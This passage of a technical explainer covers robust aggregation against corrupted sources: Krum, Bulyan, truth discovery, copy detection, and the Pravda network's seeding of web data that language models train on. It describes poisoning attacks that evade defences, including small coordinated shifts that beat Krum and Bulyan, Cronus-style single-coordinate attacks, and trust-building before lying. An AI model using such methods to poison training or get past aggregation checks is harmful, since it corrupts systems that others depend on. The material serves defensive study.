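*Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness* (2026) seems to contradict this. It proves a bound for the geometric median that doesn't depend on dimension, and one for the coordinate-wise median that is $\sqrt{d}$ times larger. The results differ because the 2026 bound for the geometric median is a multiple of the honest vectors' spread (2.25 times if one of ten vectors is bad), and that spread already grows with $\sqrt{d}$ when every coordinate is noisy.

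Filtering methods can remove the dependence on dimension. Diakonikolas and Kane start from the observation that corrupted vectors can move the mean a long way only if they push in roughly the same direction. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the vectors moves the mean by $\delta$, those vectors must lie on average at least $\delta/\varepsilon$ out in that direction. This adds at least $\varepsilon(\delta/\varepsilon)^2 = \delta^2/\varepsilon$ to the variance there. If a tenth of the vectors move the mean by 1, they add 10 to a variance that should have been 1. The method therefore works like this:

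1. Remove vectors that are obviously too far from the rest.
2. Find the direction in which the remaining vectors vary most.
3. If the variance there is close to what clean data would show, return the mean.
4. Otherwise, remove or down-weight the vectors that are most extreme in that direction, and go back to step 2.

Filtering also removes some honest vectors. It leaves in corrupted vectors whose errors cancel, but these do little harm. The remaining error depends on the corrupted fraction and on how the honest data vary, but no longer on $d$.

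Step 3 requires knowing how much clean data vary. The method also needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ vectors for well-behaved data. For training examples with 300 features ($d = 300$) and 10% corruption ($\varepsilon = 0.1$), this is about 30,000 examples, which is realistic. For updates to a model with a million parameters, at the same level of corruption, it is about 100 million updates, but a server that receives one update from each of ten machines has only ten.

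### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues designed a rule called Krum for this situation, where there are few machines and very long vectors. As the first section showed, two cooperating bad inputs can defeat a rule that picks the vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Krum prevents this by leaving distant vectors out of each total.

Let $n$ be the number of machines and $f$ the corruption budget. The score of vector $V_i$ is

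$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2,$$

where $\mathcal{N}(i)$ contains the $n-f-2$ vectors nearest to $V_i$. Krum returns the vector with the lowest score. Suppose six machines send the single numbers 0.7, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and 50, and $f = 1$. Each score then uses the three nearest neighbours.

| Update | Three nearest | Score |
|---:|---|---:|
| 0.7 | 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 | 0.61 |
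| 1.0 | 1.1, 0.7, 1.3 | 0.19 |
| 1.1 | 1.0, 1.3, 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 1.3 | 1.1, 1.0, 1.6 | 0.22 |
| 1.6 | 1.3, 1.1, 1.0 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 1.6, 1.3, 1.1 | 7,105 |

Krum picks 1.0. The mean of all six is 9.28, and the mean of the five honest updates is 1.14.

The guarantee requires $n$ to be at least $2f+3$. The winning vector has $n-f-2$ neighbours, and at most $f$ of them are bad, so at least $n-2f-2$ are honest. The condition makes this number at least one, so the winner's score always includes its distance to an honest vector. Five thermometers with $f = 2$ don't meet the condition. If three honest ones read near 20 and two bad ones both read exactly 100, each score uses only one neighbour. The distance between the two bad readings is zero, so Krum picks 100, whereas the median would be near 20. With two more honest thermometers, each score uses three neighbours, and the score of each bad reading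 rises to more than 12,000, so Krum picks an honest reading.

An implementation can run even when this condition is not met. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) points out that Krum returns an answer with four participants and $f = 1$, although the guarantee needs five. With four participants, the median and the 25% trimmed mean both average the middle two values, so their agreement is not extra evidence.

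The condition can also fail for a while and then hold again. In federated learning, phones or hospitals keep their own data and send only model updates, and usually only some of them take part in each round. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) stresses that the number of bad participants in the current round is what matters. Suppose 10 of 100 devices are bad and the server picks 10 at random each time. Krum tolerates three bad devices out of ten. In about 8 of every 1,000 rounds, the server picks four or more bad devices, and Krum's guarantee doesn't hold. The damage in those rounds may still be small, depending on what the bad devices send.

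Even when $n$ is large enough, Krum's guarantee applies only if the true update is large compared with the noise between honest machines. Under that condition, Blanchard and colleagues prove that Krum's choice points, on average, in roughly the right direction. For $n = 6$ and $f = 1$, their formula requires the true update to be more than 4.1 times the noise. In the example above, the honest updates have a standard deviation of about 0.34, so the true update would have to exceed about 1.4, but the honest updates average only 1.14. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the example, although Krum picked a sensible value. Larger batches of data reduce the noise, but the updates also shrink as training approaches a good solution, and eventually the condition fails.

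Krum also discards the work of every machine but one. Multi-Krum instead averages several low-scoring vectors. In the example, averaging the five lowest-scoring vectors gives 1.14, the honest mean. Blanchard and colleagues prove a guarantee for choosing $m$ vectors one after another, but only if $n - m > 2f + 2$. With the example's six machines, that allows only $m = 1$.

### Errors that pass as noise

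The most serious objection to these rules is that an attacker can send a plausible value instead of 50. Suppose the sixth machine sends 0.85, which is well inside the range of the honest updates. Krum selects it because its score of 0.1075 is the lowest of the six (1.1 is next with 0.1125). The median of the six is 1.05 and the plain mean is 1.09. The honest mean is still 1.14, so the plain mean, which has no protection, is the closest of the three results and Krum's is the furthest away.

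This gets worse with more coordinates. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) describes an attack that shifts every parameter slightly away from the honest average. It beats Krum because the malicious vector can be closer to the honest vectors than they are to each other. Two honest vectors with independent noise $\sigma$ in each of $d$ coordinates have an average squared distance of $2d\sigma^2$, because both are noisy. A malicious vector equal to the honest average shifted by $z\sigma$ in every coordinate has no noise of its own, so its average squared distance from each honest vector is only $(1+z^2)d\sigma^2$, which is smaller for any $z$ below 1.

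An honest vector also contains errors, but these point in random directions and partly cancel over many rounds. After 100 rounds, they add up to about $10\sigma$ per parameter, while a constant shift of $0.5\sigma$ adds up to $50\sigma$. The attacker doesn't need to see the other machines' updates, because a few corrupted machines can estimate the average and the noise from their own data, and only one of them has to send the malicious vector.

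The median has a similar problem. It depends only on the order of the values, so bad readings 0.2 standard deviations above the true value shift it by 0.14 standard deviations, the same as bad readings of a million. The shift is limited, but an outlier detector can't find the bad readings when they are that close to the true value.

Krum has another weakness in high dimensions. *Cronus* (2019) describes an attack in which a malicious vector matches the honest average everywhere except in one coordinate, where its error is huge. By the same arithmetic, its squared distance to an honest vector is about $d\sigma^2$ plus the square of that error. With a million parameters, one of them can be wrong by up to about 1,000 standard deviations before the malicious vector is further from an honest vector than another honest vector would be.

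Bulyan, a later rule, closes this gap. It runs Krum repeatedly to select $n-2f$ vectors, then takes a trimmed mean of each coordinate, dropping $2f$ extreme values. But it needs $n$ to be at least $4f+3$, as *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) notes, so tolerating ten bad machines requires 43 machines instead of Krum's 23. Bulyan also doesn't stop small shifts spread over all coordinates, and *A Little Is Enough* reports that they succeed against it.

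Reducing the noise in the updates limits how far an attacker can shift the result without being noticed. Each machine can send a running average of its recent updates (a technique called momentum) instead of the latest one. If the true update changes slowly, averaging over 100 rounds cuts the noise to a tenth, which also shrinks the largest shift that the noise can hide. A bad machine can still send any value, but a larger shift would stand out.

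Other defences look for different evidence, such as a machine's consistency over time. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) proposes using the way updates compress as a signal. It also notes that each family of defences assumes something about what malicious updates look like, and that modern attacks use updates designed to violate those assumptions. An extra signal probably makes an attack harder, but an attacker who knows about it can try to imitate it too.

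### Honest machines with unlike data

Momentum doesn't help when honest machines' updates differ for lasting reasons. A children's hospital and a hospital for elderly patients will send different updates in every round, however much each averages its own. Suppose three honest machines each send an update that raises a different parameter by 1 and leaves the other two alone. The median of every coordinate is zero, so the coordinate-wise median changes none of the parameters. The geometric median raises each parameter by a third, as the mean does.

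Krum does particularly badly when participants have unlike data, because its guarantee assumes that honest updates are similar. *SpectralKrum* (2025) reports that, on such data, Krum's accuracy averaged only 26–28% across attacks, lower than the coordinate-wise median's. The geometric median can also do poorly if the honest updates form several clusters, because it can fall between them at a point that suits no participant and slows training.

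One repair, called bucketing, is to put the machines into small random groups, average the updates within each group, and apply the robust rule to the averages. The averages resemble each other more than the original updates did, so the rule is less likely to discard an honest machine for being unusual. But a bad machine corrupts its whole group's average, so the method tolerates fewer bad machines. With 20 machines, 2 of them bad, and groups of two, the corrupted fraction of the rule's inputs can rise from 10% to 20%.

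No rule that uses only the updates can always give the right answer. Suppose eight hospitals send an update of 1 and two send an update of 2. The right answer is 1 if the two are corrupted, but 1.2, the average of all ten, if they are honest and have different patients. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases and has to return the same result, so it will be wrong by at least 0.1 in one of them. To do better, it needs other evidence, such as a record of how often each hospital has been right before.

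## Estimating how reliable each source is

A *reliability weight* is a number that the system multiplies a source's evidence by, based on the source's record, such as how often a hospital has been right before. The formula is simple if the designer knows every source's error rate. Usually nobody knows these rates, and an attacker can exploit the methods that estimate them from the sources' own answers.

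### Known error rates

Suppose source $i$ measures a quantity with a random error that averages zero and has variance $\sigma_i^2$, and suppose the sources' errors are independent. Among averages with fixed weights, the most precise one uses

$$w_i = \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2},$$

and its own variance is one divided by the sum of the weights. Say one thermometer has a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees and reads 20.0, and another has a standard deviation of 0.3 and reads 20.6. Their weights are 100 and 11.1, so the weighted mean is 20.06, with a standard deviation of 0.095. The plain mean has a standard deviation of 0.158, which is worse than using the good thermometer alone.

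The formula fails if one thermometer always reads high or if the same draught chills both. Its weights are fixed, so they also give no protection against a fault. If the better thermometer, which has 90% of the total weight, reads 10 degrees too high, the result rises by 9. A Huber estimator that divides each reading's distance from the estimate by that source's $\sigma_i$ can limit this error, but the better thermometer can still pull the result up to three times as hard as the other.

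For yes-or-no claims, let source $i$ be right with probability $p_i$, whatever the true answer is. If the errors are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = \prod_{i \text{ votes yes}} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \times \prod_{i \text{ votes no}} \frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

Taking logarithms turns this into a weighted vote with

$$w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

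Under these assumptions, no other rule is right more often. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit this result to Nitzan and Paroush (1982). An accuracy of 0.5 gives a weight of 0, 0.6 gives 0.41, 0.9 gives 2.20 and 0.99 gives 4.60. A source with an accuracy of 0.4 gets −0.41, so its "yes" counts as mild evidence for "no". An accuracy of 1 gives an infinite weight.

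*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) derives the weight $\log\big((K-1)\,p_i/(1-p_i)\big)$ for a source with accuracy $p_i$ choosing among $K$ possible answers, assuming that all wrong answers are equally likely. A source with an accuracy of 0.6 gets a weight of 1.50 on a four-option question, compared with 0.41 on a two-option question, because independent sources rarely choose the same wrong option when there are more options. If all sources are equally accurate, the best rule is a plain majority vote.

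### Unknown error rates

*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a Google search for the height of Mount Everest. The most common figure among the top results was 29,035 feet, but Wikipedia had 29,029, which the survey treats as correct. A majority vote therefore picks the wrong height, and nothing on the results page shows which site to trust.

*Truth discovery* is a family of methods that estimate the answers and the sources' reliability together:

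1. Guess the true answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Score each source by how often it agrees with those answers.
3. Turn the scores into weights and vote again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

It may seem odd that this can work when nobody supplies a correct answer, but agreement between independent sources does contain information about their accuracy. Two sources agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if $a_{ij}$ is how often sources $i$ and $j$ agree on yes-or-no claims,

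$$2a_{ij} - 1 = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1).$$

Three sources give three such equations for three unknown accuracies. If A and B agree 74% of the time, A and C 66%, and B and C 62%, one solution is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The other is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, in which every source is usually wrong. Both solutions fit the votes equally well, so choosing between them requires assuming that the sources are right more often than not.

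The Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979, gives the loop a probabilistic basis. In its full form, it estimates a confusion matrix for each source, which is a table of how often the source gives each answer for each true answer. This can represent, for example, an inspector who misses many faults but rarely reports a false one. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, analyse a simpler version with one accuracy per source. The usual way to fit this version is expectation maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. The M-step sets each source's accuracy to the average probability that its answers are right. The E-step recalculates the probability of each answer with the log-odds formula above.

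Suppose three directories list whether four shops open on Sundays.

| | Shop 1 | Shop 2 | Shop 3 | Shop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directory A | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Directory B | yes | yes | no | no |
| Directory C | yes | no | yes | yes |

The starting probability for each shop is its share of "yes" votes. In the first M-step, A gets full credit for shop 1 and two thirds for each of the others, which averages 0.75. B gets 0.67 and C gets 0.58, so their weights are 1.10, 0.69 and 0.34. For shop 4, the first E-step adds the weights of A and C and subtracts B's. The total is 0.74, which corresponds to a probability of 0.68.

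| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy of A | – | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy of B | – | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy of C | – | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Shop 1 opens | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Shop 2 opens | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Shop 3 opens | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Shop 4 opens | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

A and B agree on three shops, so each raises the other's estimated accuracy, while C's falls. After two rounds, C's estimated accuracy is just below one half, so its "yes" for shop 4 now counts as evidence that the shop is closed. By round four, the probability that shop 4 is open has dropped to 0.38, although two of the three directories list it as open.

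Four claims are far too few to justify that reversal. A *prior*, a starting belief about accuracy, prevents it. If the M-step treats each directory as having already answered ten questions, seven of them correctly, the probability for shop 4 settles at about 0.67.

### Comparisons with a plain majority

Gao and Zhou prove that the Dawid–Skene model can do much better than a majority vote when a few experts sit among many people who guess. If 100 of 10,000 labellers are always right and the rest toss coins, the majority is wrong about 16% of the time, because the experts' 100 votes only about match the typical gap between right and wrong guesses. EM can find the experts because they consistently agree with each other.

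They also describe a case where half the labellers know one topic, half know another, and everyone guesses outside their own. If questions on the second topic are rare, almost all the evidence about accuracy comes from the first. EM then gives the first group most of the weight even on the second topic, where that group is guessing. Scoring each labeller separately on each topic would avoid this, if the designer knows which topic each question belongs to.

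*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) simulated twelve annotators: five experts, five mediocre ones and two who were usually wrong. Dawid–Skene recovered six to seven percentage points more labels than a majority vote, or 3.0 to 3.5 points more when there were no adversarial annotators. The simulation suited Dawid–Skene because the annotators' errors were independent and their accuracies stayed constant.

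The same simulation tested a simpler rule from a production system. Each annotator starts with a weight of 1, which rises by 0.1 for each agreement with the consensus, up to a maximum of 2, and falls by 0.1 for each disagreement. This rule barely beat majority voting. An annotator who agrees only 60% of the time still gains 0.02 per item on average and reaches the maximum after about 50 items, so experts and mediocre annotators end up with the same weight.

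Real data give smaller gains. Waguih and Berti-Équille (2014), in *Truth Discovery Algorithms*, compared twelve methods on five real datasets. The best method on each dataset beat majority voting's precision (the share of accepted values that are true) by about three percentage points on average, and the methods were often many times slower. The largest gain was on flight times, where the Accu algorithm reached 91% and majority voting 82%. But Accu also detects sources that copy each other, and the version without that step scored only 79%.

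In one set of artificial tests, most methods did worse than random guessing when 80% of the sources were always wrong and each question had only a few competing values. With more values, the wrong sources tend to disagree with each other and results generally improve. When most labellers are good, there is little room to improve on a majority vote. *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) reports that EM was significantly better than a majority vote in only five of 70 settings with high expertise.

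Researchers now apply these methods to labels from language models. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests treating each model or prompt variant as a separate rater in a Dawid–Skene model, and *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) still uses the Dawid–Skene model, which dates from 1979, as a baseline. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) instead combines labels from eleven models by plain majority vote. It cites earlier findings that majority voting does better than complex aggregation models when all 10 to 20 annotators are fairly good.

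Ai and colleagues estimated the accuracy of four language models from how often they agreed, then combined their answers using the log-odds weights. The weighted vote beat the majority vote by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points on three datasets. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the best single model scored 91.0% and the weighted vote 90.4%, but finding the best model requires correct answers. On the questions where at least two models chose the same wrong option, the majority vote was right 17% of the time and the weighted vote 25%. These questions are hard because they were selected for shared errors.

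### When the best source outvotes the rest

If one source has an accuracy of 0.9 and three others have an accuracy of 0.6 on a yes-or-no question, the best source has a weight of 2.20 and the others have 0.41 each, or 1.22 together. The vote therefore always returns the best source's answer, even when the other three all disagree with it. Any source with an accuracy above about 0.77 would also outweigh these three combined.

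This is the correct use of the evidence if the accuracies are right. But whoever corrupts the best source controls every answer, because the weighting rule makes the system depend on a single input again.

A *weight cap* sets a maximum. With a cap of 1.0, the three weaker sources can outvote the best one when they agree, and the best one wins otherwise. The capped vote is right in two cases:

- The best source is right and the other three are not all wrong: 0.9 × (1 − 0.4³) = 0.842.
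- The best source is wrong and the other three are all right: 0.1 × 0.6³ = 0.022.

The total is 0.864, so the cap lowers clean accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. Any cap between 0.41 and 1.21 produces the same decisions here.

| Rule | Clean accuracy | Accuracy if the best source is always wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Log-odds weights | 90.0% | 0% |
| Log-odds weights capped at 1.0 | 86.4% | 21.6% |
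| Equal weights, ties broken at random | 75.6% | 43.2% |
| Best source left out | 64.8% | 64.8% |

The last column shows how little the cap achieves with so few other sources. The corrupted source no longer determines every answer alone, but its answer still wins whenever one of the others happens to agree with it. The cap improves average accuracy only if the best source is corrupted more than one time in seven. With nine sources at 0.6 instead of three, the cap lowers accuracy without an attack by 4.5 points and raises accuracy under attack from 7% to 48%, which seems a much better trade-off.

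A cap also makes certificates possible. As explained in the previous section, a weighted vote is safe against one corrupted source if the gap exceeds twice the heaviest weight. Without the cap, the four weights add up to 3.41 and twice the heaviest is 4.39, so even a unanimous vote falls short. With the cap, a unanimous vote has a gap of 2.22, just over the 2.0 required. But only about one vote in five is unanimous, so a system that must certify its answers would abstain on the rest.

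Some versions of EM cap the weights for a different reason, to keep the algorithm stable, and such a cap can be too loose for security. Gao and Zhou keep every estimated accuracy between $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, because an estimate that reaches 0 or 1 stays there. This limits the weights to $\log((1-\lambda)/\lambda)$. But their theorem needs $\lambda$ to be below one eighth, which puts the limit above about 1.95, and a source with that weight still outvotes the three weaker sources.

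The loop for numerical measurements has a similar problem. The closer the estimated truth is to one sensor's readings, the smaller that sensor's estimated variance becomes and the more weight it gets in the next round. Setting a minimum variance for every sensor keeps this weight from growing without limit.

### When most sources are wrong together

Suppose an honest source has an accuracy of 0.9, and two others are copies of each other with an accuracy of 0.8. The copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with the honest source 74% of the time. From these figures, the agreement equations estimate an accuracy of 1.0 for each copy and 0.74 for the honest source. The equations rate the two least accurate sources as perfect, and they lower the honest source's estimate each time it is right and the copies are wrong.

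Running the loop longer doesn't help, since the estimates already fit the data. Capping each source doesn't help either, because two copies at 1.0 still outvote one honest source at 1.0. The system has to detect that the copies are not independent, which the next section covers.

A learned system can also cause this problem. In the production system Beskorovainyi describes, a model trained on the annotators' labels later joins them as another voter. It can then confirm errors it learned from them. Beskorovainyi suggests capping the model's weight and having only people label a fixed share of items, but has not tested either measure.

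The most direct remedy is to include *anchors*, questions whose answers the designer already knows. They can expose two copies that agree on a falsehood, and they show which of the two solutions to the agreement equations is correct. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined two language-model classifiers with Dawid–Skene, starting from 400 human labels. Those labels matter a great deal because disagreement between only two sources can't show which one is wrong. Mukherjee (2017), in *Probabilistic Graphical Models for Credibility Analysis in Evolving Online Communities*, similarly uses partial expert knowledge to judge claims about drug side effects in health forums.

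Anchors are expensive and still leave a lot of uncertainty about a source's accuracy. A source that gets 90 of 100 anchors right has a true accuracy of roughly 0.84 to 0.96, so its weight could be anywhere from 1.7 to 3.2. A cautious designer would use the lower figure. Anchors should also look like ordinary questions, because an attacker who recognises them can answer them honestly and lie on the rest. A later section uses a trusted set in a similar way to weigh suppliers of training data.

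### Old records and new sources

An attacker who controls a source can answer honestly until the source has a high weight, then use that weight to lie on an important question. Easy questions make this easier, because a source can build a good record by repeating what every other source says. Li and colleagues mention that some methods remove questions on which all sources agree before scoring, but they warn that this changes the reliability estimates, so designers should check its effect first.

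Suppose a source has 1,000 right answers on record and no wrong ones. To avoid an infinite weight, the system adds one imaginary answer of each kind, which gives the source a weight of 6.9. If the source then gives only wrong answers and the system detects each one, the three sources with an accuracy of 0.6 can outvote it only after 296 wrong answers.

*Decay* shortens this by gradually forgetting old answers. If each new answer multiplies the old counts by 0.98, the record holds the equivalent of 50 answers. The starting weight falls to 3.9, and 13 lies are enough. But estimates for honest sources become noisier, and 13 lies may still be too many if an attacker needs only one to succeed.

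Decay also works only if the system detects the lies. If the source outvotes all the others, the loop treats its answers as true and the source's weight never falls. Decay therefore needs to be combined with a cap or anchors. If one question in twenty is an anchor, the source will have told about 260 lies by the time the 13 are detected.

There is little evidence on how well estimating reliability works against an attacker who earns trust in order to abuse it later. Beskorovainyi's annotators had fixed accuracies. Mukherjee models expertise that changes over time, but the aim is to track community members as they gain experience, whereas an attacker can change from one question to the next.

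New sources have the opposite problem, because they have no record. The prior used for the directories, seven right out of ten, would immediately give each one a weight of 0.85. An attacker who opened three accounts would have a combined weight of 2.54, more than the source with an accuracy of 0.9. Beskorovainyi's production rule has the same weakness, since two new accounts together carry as much weight as one annotator at the maximum.

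A prior of five right out of ten is safer. A newcomer then starts with a weight of zero and needs nine correct answers in a row to reach 1.0. If those answers must be on anchors, an attacker gains nothing by opening more accounts until each has passed the test. Honest newcomers also have to wait, so it makes sense to give them anchors early.

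## Checking that the sources are independent

Combining sources works because their separate errors partly cancel, but errors with a common origin remain. Weighting each source by its own record can't reveal these shared errors. Ten sources that share errors can therefore provide less evidence than two independent ones.

### The effective number of sources

Suppose $n$ sources measure the same quantity, each with an error of variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they are identical. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, each equal to $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the mean:

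$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big).$$

The mean of $m$ independent sources has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the *effective number of sources*, the number of independent sources that would be as informative as the correlated ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Ten sources with a pairwise correlation of $\rho = 0.5$ count as $10/(1 + 9 \times 0.5)$, or about 1.8, independent sources. A thousand count as about 1.998, and the count never exceeds $1/\rho = 2$, however many sources are added.

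Suppose ten thermometers each have a standard deviation of 0.3 degrees, and half of that variance comes from a draught that chills them all. Their mean has a standard deviation of 0.22, compared with 0.095 if their errors were independent. The draught moves the readings together, so it doesn't increase the spread between them. Estimating the standard deviation of the mean from that spread would give about 0.07, less than a third of the true figure. Measuring $\rho$, the correlation between errors, therefore requires comparing the readings with a trusted reference, or the answers with anchors.

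Adding one equally precise thermometer outside the draught raises the effective number from 1.8 to 2.8, if the designer weights it properly. Adding 990 more in the draught would raise it by less.

The effective number of sources measures accuracy, not security. Ten sensors with unrelated errors may all receive software updates from one company, so anyone who controls the updates can corrupt all ten. The designer therefore has to count separately controlled sources for the corruption budget.

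### Shared mistakes as evidence of copying

An unusual mistake shared by two sources is stronger evidence of copying than a shared correct answer, since independent sources can agree simply because both are right. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) turns this observation into a test for copying and illustrates it with five sources that list the employers of five researchers.

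| Source | Stonebraker | Dewitt | Bernstein | Carey | Halevy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | MIT | MSR | MSR | UCI | Google |
| B | Berkeley | MSR | MSR | AT&T | Google |
| C | MIT | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |
| D | MIT | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |
| E | MS | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |

Only source A is right about everyone. D and E copied from C, and E made an error in copying. A majority vote gets Dewitt, Carey and Halevy wrong.

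Suppose an independent source is wrong 20% of the time, in which case it gives one of ten equally likely false values. Suppose also that a copier copies 80% of its entries and fills in the rest independently. Two independent sources give the same false value with probability 10 × 0.02² = 0.004. If one copies from the other, the probability is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.004 = 0.161, so a shared false value multiplies the odds of copying by about 40. A shared correct value has probability 0.64 without copying and 0.768 with it, so it multiplies the odds by only 1.2. A disagreement multiplies them by 0.2.

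C and D share two correct values and three false ones, which multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2² × 40.2³, or about 94,000. A and B share three correct values and differ on two, which multiplies the odds by 1.2³ × 0.2², or about 0.07. If the designer assumes at the start a 20% chance that any pair is dependent, the chance rises above 99.99% for C and D and falls to 1.7% for A and B. With these settings, one shared false value raises the odds of copying about as much as 20 shared correct values.

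A shared mistake must be rare to be strong evidence that two sources are not independent. If half of all sources that err give the same wrong value, as might happen with a popular but wrong height for Mount Everest, sharing that value multiplies the odds of dependence by only 8. Dong and colleagues extend their model to cover cases where some false values are more common than others.

The test also requires knowing which values are false, which in turn requires knowing who copied. Dong and colleagues alternate between the two problems until the results stop changing. The outcome depends heavily on the starting point. If the system began by taking the majority's answers as true, it would identify the wrong pair as copiers, because A and B would appear to share two mistakes. The same arithmetic would then multiply their odds of copying by 78, compared with 2.5 for C and D.

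Anchors are a safer starting point than the agreement equations. In the previous section, the equations gave a perfect accuracy for two copies whose actual accuracy was 0.8. On 50 anchors, the copies would make the same mistakes, about ten in all, and never differ. Two independent sources with the same accuracy would both be wrong on about two anchors, and exactly one of them would be wrong on about 16.

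Once the system has found a copier, it can reduce the copier's vote instead of ignoring the copier entirely, because a copier may check or add some entries itself. If D and E each copy 80% of their entries from C, each gets 0.2 of a vote, which brings the total with C's full vote to 1.4. The correct employers of Dewitt and Halevy now win by 2 to 1.4. BEA, the wrong employer for Carey, still wins because A and B disagree. Dong and colleagues fix this error by also giving more weight to accurate sources.

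The calculation doesn't show which source copied the other. A source is more likely to be the copier if its shared entries are much more or less accurate than the rest of its entries. Even so, an attacker could copy an honest source, mistakes included, to reduce that source's vote. Giving each group of dependent sources one vote in total, regardless of which one copied, limits the damage.

### Origins and fake identities

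If provenance records exist, looking up where sources got their evidence is more reliable than inferring it from their mistakes. A record might list a web page's owner, publication date and cited sources, or a sensor's manufacturer, production batch and power supply. The designer can then group sources that share an entry that could cause them to make the same error.

Near-duplicate detection helps when the records are missing. A common method splits each text into overlapping runs of words, then divides the number of runs the two texts share by the number of distinct runs in the two texts combined. "The bridge opened in 1931 after four years of work" contains eight runs of three words. Changing "four" to "three" alters three of them, so the two sentences share 5 of 11 distinct runs and score 0.45. A paraphrase or a translation can score zero while making the same claim, so this method mostly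 catches copying with little rewording.

An attacker can also create sources, as in a *Sybil attack*, where one actor poses as many. In an earlier section's vote, which split 7, 2 and 1, an attacker had to add five voters to force a tie. That offers some protection if each voter is a hospital, but hardly any if each is a web page. A corruption budget therefore has to count something that is hard to create in large numbers, such as verified organisations, rather than accounts or domain names.

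The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, shows the scale this can reach. In *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks misinformation, counts 150 domains aimed at 49 countries in dozens of languages. NewsGuard says the sites seem independent, but the French agency Viginum traced their administration to one IT company in Crimea. The sites mostly republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. According to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, the German broadcaster NDR found that the German edition had published over 800,000 articles in three years, and that 80% of its sources were Telegram channels.

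Some of this material has reached training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports finding content from the Pravda network in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. This doesn't show how much the content changes a model's answers. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering Russian-language training data by origin, removing domains under EU sanctions, including the network's. But NewsGuard points out that the network keeps adding domains, and that blocking all of them would still leave the outlets they copy from.

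A stricter policy would count all pages of unknown origin as a single vote. An attacker would then gain nothing by adding new domains, but legitimate small sites would also lose most of their influence.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models tend to make the same mistakes, so asking several of them the same question may not give independent answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Helm, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

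Models from the same company agreed on more mistakes, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Kim and colleagues' regression on Helm predicts that two models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would agree on about 74% of their shared mistakes. If they also come from the same company, that figure rises by only about two percentage points. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the test questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. The copying test above would flag this pair, but it couldn't show whether the cause was a shared base model, shared training data or something else.

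These percentages describe cases where both models are wrong, but the accuracy of an ensemble, a system that combines several models, also depends on how often that happens. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of questions and both give the same wrong answer on 1.3%, so an answer they agree on is wrong about 2% of the time. If instead their errors have a correlation of 0.5 and they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss, both are right on 72% of questions and both give the same wrong answer on 7.2%. The models then agree more often, but an answer they agree on is wrong about 9% of the time.

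*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines both effects in one measure. Each model answers questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, five times. Among pairs of answers with at least one error, the measure is the share in which both models give the same wrong answer. It ranges from 0.021 to 0.465 across four pairs of models that the paper uses as illustrations. So some combinations of models provide far more independent evidence than others, and it makes sense to choose them by testing them on the kind of question the system handles rather than by which company made them.

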